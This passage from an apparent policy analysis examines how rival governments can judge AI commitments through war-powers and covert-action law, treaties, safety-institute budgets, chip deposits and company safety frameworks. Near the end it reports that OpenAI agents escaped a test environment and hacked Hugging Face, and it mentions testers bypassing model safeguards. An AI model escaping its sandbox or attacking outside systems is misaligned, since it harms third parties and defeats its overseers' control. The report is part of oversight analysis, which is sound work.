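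If Congress bans the automation of nuclear launch decisions, it will mostly be forbidding something no president is known to want. Like a simple pledge of human control, the ban would therefore reveal little about a president's intentions. But it would be more reassuring than a pledge, because a later president who wanted to automate those decisions lawfully would first have to persuade Congress, in public, to change the law.

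### Civilian AI laws and treaties

A law that is hard to repeal may still not cover the AI uses a rival fears. The European Union's AI Act is in many respects the strongest AI law that any major power has passed. Repealing it would take a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, and companies that break it face large fines. But Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. The preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the better framework for regulating the use of lethal force.

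The EU's AI Act covers a military system only if someone also uses it for another purpose, such as policing. The Russian military therefore learns almost nothing from the Act about how a European army will use AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, also excludes national defence.

Compliance with treaties that do cover weapons can be hard to check. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, joined it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Promises about AI are likely to be at least as hard to check, so a treaty that merely repeated them would give a rival little extra security.

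A government can also easily leave a treaty openly. In 2019 Congress required the US government to give it 120 days' notice before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The first Trump administration announced the US withdrawal in May 2020 without giving that notice, and Justice Department lawyers later called the requirement unconstitutional. Congress has since passed a law, still untested, that bars a president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. An AI treaty with a similar restriction would be more convincing than one without it, though a rival would have to guess how the courts would treat the restriction.

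### Bringing Congress into the decision to strike

Most of these measures govern how the military builds and tests weapons, but a rival that fears a decisive American lead worries more about a decision to use that lead. Patell and Guest therefore propose changes to three bodies of law that determine who hears about such a decision and when. They are mainly concerned with a first strike, a nuclear or non-nuclear attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

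One of the three is the law on war powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who uses force must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days if Congress has not approved. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration argued that its 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense, and that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme needed no approval from Congress.

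The timing is an even greater problem for AI. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's command network might be over in an hour, long before the first report was due. Patell and Guest suggest requiring a president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state or, more ambitiously, giving Congress more say in whether to start a war.

Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. A first strike by autonomous systems could fall outside both parts of the definition. Congress never passed that bill or two similar ones that Patell and Guest discuss.

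Courts have been reluctant to enforce the existing limits. When members of Congress sued President Clinton because the 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia had lasted more than 60 days, a federal appeals court ruled that they had no standing. Congress's power over money is more effective, but it works slowly, so refusing funds may shorten a long war but can't stop a strike that has already succeeded. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that by mid-November Congress had not approved a request for $67 billion for operations against Iran, and that neither chamber's defence bill would end the hostilities.

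Patell and Guest then turn to covert action, where the government intends to hide its role. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving an operation and before it begins. They identify three exceptions:

- In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders.
- The president can give no advance notice at all, and then has to inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law doesn't define.
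- After 180 days, the president can go on withholding information from the full committees by notifying the Gang of Eight that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

Together, these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline, ending the 180-day exception, and also notifying the committees on the armed services and foreign affairs when an operation could count as a use of force.

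A first strike should be harder to plan quietly if more legislators know about it. Suppose each legislator who knows has a 1% chance of objecting strongly enough to make the plan public, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one does so is about 8% if eight know and about 33% if 40 know. The true figures are unknown, and legislators of one party may all support the president.

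The third area is special access programs, the security rules for the Pentagon's most sensitive projects. Weapons that advanced AI helped invent would probably fall under them. The defence secretary can give a project "waived" status, which leaves some information out of reports and limits the rest to a few senior members and staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest propose that the Pentagon stop using this status for weapons derived from AI, or that Congress ban the practice by law. They also propose that the Pentagon declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and that it involve its policy chief, who helps oversee the programs, in talks with other countries.

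A ban on waived status would bind the Pentagon much more strongly as a statute than as the Pentagon's own policy. The Pentagon could reverse its policy as easily as it can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, perhaps without publishing the change, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

Unlike the threat of foreign retaliation, the domestic penalties in all these proposals could still constrain the president after the country gained a large AI lead, unless the same AI systems also helped the president escape control at home. The lead wouldn't by itself weaken Congress or the courts against the president.

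The penalty still depends on Congress objecting, and members may approve of a strike that seems likely to succeed. A rival would also have no way of knowing what members were willing to accept in a closed briefing, so a consultation rule may reassure Beijing less than it reassures Americans who already trust Congress.

### What a law can mean in China

American law can constrain a president because other institutions have some independent power to apply it. In China the courts are subordinate to the Communist Party, whose leadership the constitution describes as the defining feature of the political system. Chinese courts can't strike down a law as unconstitutional, and the party controls the legislature's standing committee, which has the power to interpret laws. The party also commands the armed forces through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

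The Chinese Communist Party can change the constitution when a limit becomes inconvenient. In 2018 the National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, with three abstentions. A written limit on military AI would be no better protected if the leadership wanted to remove it.

Such a limit could still constrain lower-ranking officials. Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa's *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection of studies of courts under authoritarian governments, describes how rulers use law to control their own officials. Suppose Beijing passed a law requiring an officer to approve every target that an AI system selects. The leadership could use the law to punish a colonel who ignored it, but nobody could use it to punish the leadership for ordering the colonel to do so.

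An American analyst should read a Chinese law mainly as a declaration about procedure. It would be some evidence that Beijing wanted to prevent accidents and unauthorised attacks, especially if Beijing also published the military regulations implementing it. It would be much weaker evidence of how Beijing intended to use its weapons.

Comparing the two countries by their reported lapses can mislead in the other direction, by making the Pentagon look less careful than China's army. The Government Accountability Office publishes evidence that the Pentagon neglects its own guidelines, while China has no independent auditor that does the same for its army. Letting auditors publish embarrassing findings is some evidence in a state's favour, as is admitting a severe accident.

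### Does legal commitment change behaviour?

States that accept a legal obligation usually comply with it. This could be because the law constrains them, or because only states that already meant to comply accept the obligation. Political scientists have debated these two explanations using a rule of the International Monetary Fund as a test case.

Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, a member promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Members could join the Fund without accepting this obligation at once, and many waited for decades. Researchers could therefore compare governments that had made the commitment with those that had not.

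Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, analysed data on more than 100 countries over about three decades. She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, after allowing for economic conditions and other differences. They were also more likely to comply if other countries in their region did. She concluded that governments worried more about their reputation in competitive markets than about pressure from the Fund.

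Jana von Stein (2005) replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the two groups of countries differed from the start. The Fund encouraged governments to remove their restrictions, and to be confident they wouldn't need new ones, before accepting the obligation. Some differences, such as a government's private determination to keep its markets open, don't appear in any data set. When von Stein used a statistical model that allowed such hidden factors to influence both the decision to commit and the later decision to comply, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

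Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the hidden factors. They compared committed governments with otherwise similar uncommitted ones and still found that commitment reduced restrictions. But they could match countries only on measured characteristics, so their comparison doesn't fully answer von Stein's objection.

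A country may accept Article VIII under one government and later elect another that likes the rule less. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren (2009) found that the commitment still made restrictions less likely after such shifts, which is hard to explain if treaties only screen for countries that would have complied anyway. Their result is the closest of these to the type-shift problem.

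A law limiting military AI can tell a rival that a state is more likely to be restrained, even if the law has no effect on conduct. Suppose that half of all states are restrained and half are aggressive, and that 60% of the restrained states and 20% of the aggressive ones pass such a law. Suppose also that 5% of restrained states and 80% of aggressive ones will exceed the limit, whether or not they have the law. About 24% of the states with the law will then exceed the limit, compared with 55% of those without it. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the law had a large effect.

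Suppose instead that a law constrains aggressive states, halving the proportion that exceed the limit. The table shows the risk that a state with the law will exceed the limit, both under the government that passed the law and after a change of government that leaves the rival with no idea of the state's type. In the "constrains only" row, both types are equally likely to pass the law.

| What the law does | Risk under the first government | Risk after a change of government |
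|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 24% | 43% |
| Constrains only | 23% | 23% |
| Does both | 14% | 23% |

A law that only screens and a law that only constrains look almost the same until the government changes. If von Stein is right, a rival should treat an AI law as evidence about the people who passed it and reassess it after each election. If Simmons is right, the law keeps some of its value under a new government, and the rival should study who would enforce it.

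A president's signature on an American defence act is weak evidence that the president supports its section on AI. A president who dislikes the section may sign anyway because the act also authorises the rest of the Pentagon's work. A foreign analyst who reads the section therefore learns more about the congressional committees that wrote it than about the president who commands the forces.

The case for constraint is also weaker for secret weapons than for currency rules. Importers and investors notice when a government blocks payments, and the Fund publishes a yearly survey of restrictions. If governments comply because they fear for their reputations, a law on AI should bind best where outsiders can see a breach. Anyone will be able to see whether the Pentagon publishes the steering committee's report by its due date of 31 January 2027. A congressional ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions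 would be far more important, but a breach of it could stay hidden for years.

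## Safety institutes, budgets and deposits as proof of commitment

A foreign analyst who can't tell whether a government obeys its own AI laws can still look at what it has built and paid for. Since 2023, Britain, the United States, China and several other countries have set up organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. CSET counts large investments in testing infrastructure as sunk costs, so these institutes are obvious candidates for costly signals.

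In the formal model, sunk costs do not show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would pay more than a restrained one to avoid a preventive war. Actual safety institutes are even weaker evidence of restraint, because they cost little and much of their work would also help a state that wanted better weapons.

### What the institutes cost

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute at a summit in November 2023. Its staff try to make AI models give dangerous help, such as instructions for producing anthrax, and tell the models' developers what they find. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. But the institute can't order a company to fix anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their best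 models.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) wrote to Parliament that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department and gain a team on criminal misuse. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised that the institute's work "won't change". The government gave up very little by renaming the institute, and four months later it set aside another £240 million for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

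The Biden administration created an American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role was largely unchanged. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), just after President Trump ordered the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Because the order applied to every agency, a rival could learn nothing about the centre from its new name.

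Stopping the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models drew more political opposition than renaming it, and the administration tolerated that opposition. In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. OpenAI and other companies lobbied for the centre, a Republican senator wrote to the White House on its behalf, and in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

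China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It links existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and seems mainly to represent them abroad and advise the government. Setting it up probably cost Beijing little, since its members already had staff and funding. It does not appear to have published a budget, so foreign analysts can't tell how much it costs.

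| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | CAISSI | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | Not known |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK total | Not known |
| Main work | Testing models, research on safeguards, advice to government | Testing models, voluntary standards, assessing foreign AI | Representing Chinese experts abroad, advice to government |
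| Power over companies | None | None | None known |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. In October 2026, the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The American budget figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), and the staff comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

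Britain spends about £1 a year per resident on its institute, and the United States about three cents. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that a sponsor of legislation to establish the American centre in law thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. A government with a secret weapons programme to protect could easily afford even that.

### The default-spending problem

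Larger budgets wouldn't solve the problem, because governments have good reasons to test AI other than reassuring a rival. To judge a state's intent from its safety institute, the rival has to subtract from the institute's budget whatever the state would have spent anyway.

Suppose a testing centre costs 3 and preventing accidents is worth 2 to any state. An aggressive state gains another 2, because the same tests make its weapons more reliable and show which models are best at attacking. A restrained state therefore loses 1 overall by building the centre, while an aggressive state gains 1 overall and would build it even if nobody were watching.

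Now add the value of being trusted, which in the earlier test-site example was 4 for a restrained state and 6 for an aggressive one. The restrained state would pay up to 6 for the centre and the aggressive state up to 10. At any price below 6 both build it, and between 6 and 10 only the aggressive state does. In general, if *u* is what the centre is worth for the state's own purposes, *v* the value of being trusted and *c* the cost, the centre separates the types in the right direction only when

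$$u_A + v_A < c < u_R + v_R$$

and no cost can satisfy this if the aggressive state values both things at least as much as the restrained one does.

In practice, safety testing overlaps with weapons work. The British institute measures how well models can carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled hacker about 20 hours. An agency choosing a model for a real attack would want the same test. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers in the United States often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements with them allow for testing in classified settings. This is a sensible way to discover what a criminal might do with a stolen model, but the government would also learn what it could do with the model itself.

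Governments also say openly that they expect to benefit from this spending. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise the American centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, partly to advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) justifies Britain's wider spending on AI security partly on the grounds that it will give investors confidence. The Chinese government therefore has no reason to see either budget as a sacrifice for China's benefit.

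The institutes still have some value to a rival, because a country that tests its AI well is less likely to lose control of a system that then attacks its neighbours' networks. A rival may fear such an accident more than a deliberate attack. Spending on tests is reasonable evidence for a declaration of process if the government acts on the results, but very weak evidence for a declaration of intent.

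### Spending that an aggressive state would avoid

A rival can avoid the default-spending problem by ignoring the institute's total budget and looking for activities that an aggressive state would want to leave out.

The best candidate for proof of commitment is access for foreign inspectors, as in the test-site example, because it does nothing to improve the host's weapons and could expose a forbidden programme. The nearest existing practice is British testing of American models. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

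This still falls far short of inspection. Britain is an American ally, the model was commercial, and the company could choose whether to share it. In September 2026, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* covered a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A foreign tester whose access depends on a company's goodwill can't offer a third country much assurance. To learn anything about American intentions, China would need its own inspectors, or people it trusted, to have the right to enter military sites, preferably at short notice.

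The value of joint testing as a signal varies more, because it depends on which systems are tested. If American and Chinese experts tested a model that anyone can download, neither side would reveal a secret, and even an aggressive state would happily take part to learn how its rival detects dangerous behaviour. Joint testing would be evidence of intent only if each side brought a system it would rather not show. Testing a public model could still help the two governments agree on what counts as a serious failure, which they would need for their planned incident channel.

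Honest states would also rather not show such systems, so the method of testing matters. In March 2026 the American centre began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. Such methods, like the covers on New START warheads, would help only if the test could still expose a forbidden system.

Publishing bad results is a less expensive way to signal commitment, but it works only if the results are bad for the government that funds the institute. In 2025 the British institute reported that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested (DSIT, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Most of the leading developers are American, so the finding embarrassed foreign companies more than it did the British government.

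In a blunter letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026, the institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter while he was campaigning for an international agreement on AI, so the letter supported his policy. It would have been a much stronger signal if it had called a British military system unsafe.

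The American record looks selective. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, after the order to stop publishing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale also published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the centre in October. The halt wasn't total, but a reader in Beijing would notice that the exceptions included a report on a Chinese model, and an aggressive state has good reason to publish its rival's weaknesses.

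A government could make its publications more informative by committing to publish before it knows the results. If an institute had to publish every assessment within 90 days, including those of its own government's systems, a missing report would suggest bad results. The Government Accountability Office's audit of Pentagon AI projects comes closer to this than anything from the safety institutes, because the auditors answer to Congress rather than to the department they criticized.

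### Do institutions bind the governments that create them?

Money that a government has already spent on an institute can't influence its later choices, but the institute itself might. It hires people who care about its work, and companies and ministries build its tests into their routines. Legislators and firms that benefit from it may then defend it. The institute could therefore make a later change of policy harder, even if founding it revealed nothing about the government's intentions. In that case, the sunk cost would have become a weak form of tying hands.

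The renamings offer some support for this idea, because both institutes kept their main tasks when a new government changed their names. In Britain the institute has survived a change of governing party and three prime ministers, and its budget has grown. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. In the United States, the centre kept testing models after the White House removed a new director four days into the job in April 2026. The centre's relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from the Biden administration.

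The institution failed a harder test when officials halted publication, which they could do without a new law. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence when the government blocked Anthropic's most powerful models in June.

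The American government kept the testing, which it wanted anyway. It most easily dropped publication, the part that a foreign government could see. This is one case, and publication may resume, but it is roughly what one would expect from the default-spending problem. A rival needs routines to continue even when they don't serve the government that sponsors them, which is when they are most likely to be dropped.

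The centre's defenders were not trying to reassure China either. In a letter to the administration, Senator Ted Budd asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", partly because the centre had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Supporters like him might protect the centre's budget for years but would be unlikely to push for a Chinese inspector's right to visit.

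Law could make the institutions harder to override, but neither government had given its institute much legal protection when an MP asked in July 2025 whether the British institute would get statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

An institute can also influence a government by changing what its leaders believe. Burnham cited his institute's letter when he warned that AI might outpace human control, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A rival might reasonably conclude that a government with such advisers is more likely to take accidents seriously, but it couldn't tell from the letter whether that government would be any less willing to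 use a military lead.

### Holding AI chips as a deposit

A state could hand over something valuable that it would lose by breaking its promise, instead of spending money it can't recover. Patell and Guest propose an escrow, in which an independent third party holds the asset until the owner has met its obligations. In Quek's terms this is a reducible cost. It avoids the default-spending problem because, even if a state may have had its own reasons for putting computing power abroad, the deposit still binds it as long as somebody else can take that computing power away.

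One difficulty is deciding when to return the deposit. If the state gets it back after ten years, an aggressive government could behave well until then, collect it and attack. Patell and Guest propose using AI chips as the deposit and never returning them. The chips would be kept in a country the owner had little control over, and the owner would use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the deposit a fixed time after the owner reaches some level of AI capability. That would protect rivals only for a limited period, but they could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

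The right size for the deposit is also hard to determine. In the earlier examples, an aggressive state gained 5 from domination, so it had to stand to lose at least 5. Nobody knows how much a real state would gain, and a sum large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any legislature to approve. A deposit that looks enormous today might also matter little to a country that powerful AI had made far richer.

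Chips also lose value as they age. If a deposit is worth 8 today and loses 30% each year, it falls to 5.6 after one year and 3.9 after two, by which time an aggressive state would be willing to forfeit it. The owner would have to keep adding new chips. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. It isn't clear that the risk of losing artefacts would deter a government seeking world domination.

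Finally, the stronger side might simply take its deposit back. A state with a decisive advantage could use the same weapons against the host country as against its rival. If there is a probability *s* that it would recover a deposit worth *m*, the deposit deters it only when

$$(1-s)\,m \ge V_D$$

A deposit of 8 is then enough to offset a gain of 5 only if the chance of recovery, *s*, is no more than 37.5%. If the chance is 50%, the deposit has to be 10. The host can reduce *s* by preparing to destroy the chips as soon as it sees an attack, which would force the owner to strike two countries at once.

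Choosing a host is awkward for the same reason. A close ally of the owner might never carry out the penalty, while a close ally of the rival might seize the chips on a pretext or study the models running on them. The threatened loss must also be serious enough to deter the owner when it is tempted to break its commitment. A state that kept enough computing power at home to win a war could accept losing the rest.

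Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today, and aren't sure it should. If they are right, the only comfort a rival can take from the idea is a sense of what real assurance might cost. No government has made a deposit of this kind, the only form of spending discussed here that would change an aggressive state's incentives.

### Penalties that nobody has to vote for

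Automatic degradation, which would disable some of a state's own military assets after it launched a first strike, is in effect a deposit held by a machine. The Iran deal's snapback was similar. After a complaint, sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to stop them, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Iran's friends on the Council, who could have blocked new sanctions, therefore couldn't block the return of the old ones.

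The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. The rule could formally restore the sanctions, but other states still had to enforce them, and a country with a decisive AI lead might not care whether they did.

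Building the penalty into the state's own data centres removes the need for enforcement, but makes the commitment depend entirely on the trigger. Forging authenticated evidence of an attack may be harder than jamming a signal, but an enemy might fairly easily cause a false alarm in a radar or seismic sensor. Even a 2% chance of a false alarm each year means about an 18% chance of at least one over ten years.

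The state could limit the damage by having the mechanism lock its assets for a few months instead of destroying them. But if it would lose 8 from permanent destruction and only 3 from a temporary lock, the lock would not deter an aggressive state that would gain 5. A human override would prevent some disasters but would also let an aggressive government escape the penalty. Patell and Guest leave open whether there should be one.

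## What company safety commitments tell a foreign government

Private companies own the models that safety institutes test, and they make most of the declarations of process about advanced AI. A foreign government reading such a declaration has to judge whether the company will keep its word, and then how much its conduct reveals about the state it operates in.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

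In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for biological and cyber dangers, protect model weights from theft and report what their models could do.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model that none of the promises covered. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own best model. The commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Brundage sees them as an attempt to get the industry to show that it is benign, and thinks the attempt is not yet credible.

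*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

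A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may guard its weights well without describing how. Foreign intelligence services are among those most likely to steal the weights, so a company has good reason to hide these details from governments it might want to reassure. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising to, much as a government might have built a safety institute for its own reasons.

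In May 2024, twenty companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Three companies are too few to say much about Chinese developers in general, and five of the other 17 signatories hadn't published one either.

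In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies did publish against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the highest-scoring framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

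Much of the weakness was in the wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. None committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A precise framework also helps only if the company follows it, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it is often unclear whether companies do. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. But according to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed its procedures, so they did not assess whether the procedures worked.

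### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive, because competitors would have carried on during the pause.

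Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The company also set goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

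These reasons may all be sound, but the timing should worry a rival. Anthropic kept its promises while they were manageable, and in May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, a burden it considered reasonable. It then rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which compliance might have become impossible. A foreign government relying on the commitment to pause would have lost it just as it began to matter.

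The change hurt Anthropic mainly by damaging its reputation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped putting any value on safety promises from AI labs. If observers discount every company's promises after one company's breach, the company that broke its word bears only part of the harm, and the others have less to gain by keeping their promises.

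Anthropic at least announced its change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often developers disclose such changes by tracing 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

Of 392 changes in revisions that came with an account, 64% failed the test. In about half of these cases, the account mentioned the general kind of commitment affected. In the rest, it did not indicate the change at all. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI doubling the pace of research. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

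Among existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added many new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%. Developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. AI models helped code the documents, and no other person coded them independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

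A foreign ministry therefore can't rely on a developer's announcements and needs to keep its own copy of every version. Even version numbers may be unreliable, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with different text under the same label. Anthropic lists three further versions between April and the end of May 2026, each with a marked-up copy that makes the changes easier to see.

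### When a framework has legal force

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful for a large AI developer to break the promises in its own framework. The developer must publish the framework and justify any important change within 30 days, according to the text on Counsel Stack. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review.

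SB 53 binds a company to its own safety framework, but the company decides what to promise in it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company with a vaguer plan would have been harder to accuse, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less.

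The fine is also small for the largest companies. OpenAI's revenue was approaching $70 billion a year in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

European penalties are much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by signing a code of practice. Zhu writes that signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with an account of how and why it changed.

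These laws give a foreign government the most information about products sold to the public. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new model, including a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment. But developers send their summaries of the risks from models they use internally to a state emergency office, and they can redact published documents to protect American national security. An analyst in Beijing could therefore learn a fair amount about how OpenAI tests a chatbot, but very little about a model the company runs only for itself or for the Pentagon.

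Ordinary law may be a greater threat to a company that misleads people about safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants it to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices. The suit relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem.

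If California wins, false assurances could cost companies far more than they do under SB 53. A trial might also reveal documents that no foreign government could have demanded. But the attorney general's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions even after a subpoena, so even a regulator can struggle to get the information a rival government would want.

SB 53 may change or disappear. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Asking for a binding rule is better evidence than another promise, though OpenAI had its own reasons to improve monitoring after the July attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)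 counts three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, so a rival government that takes reassurance from SB 53 has to allow for another.

### Washington's private rules

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements, backed by powers it can use with little warning. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining the most powerful models before release. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers had complained about the secrecy of the rules.

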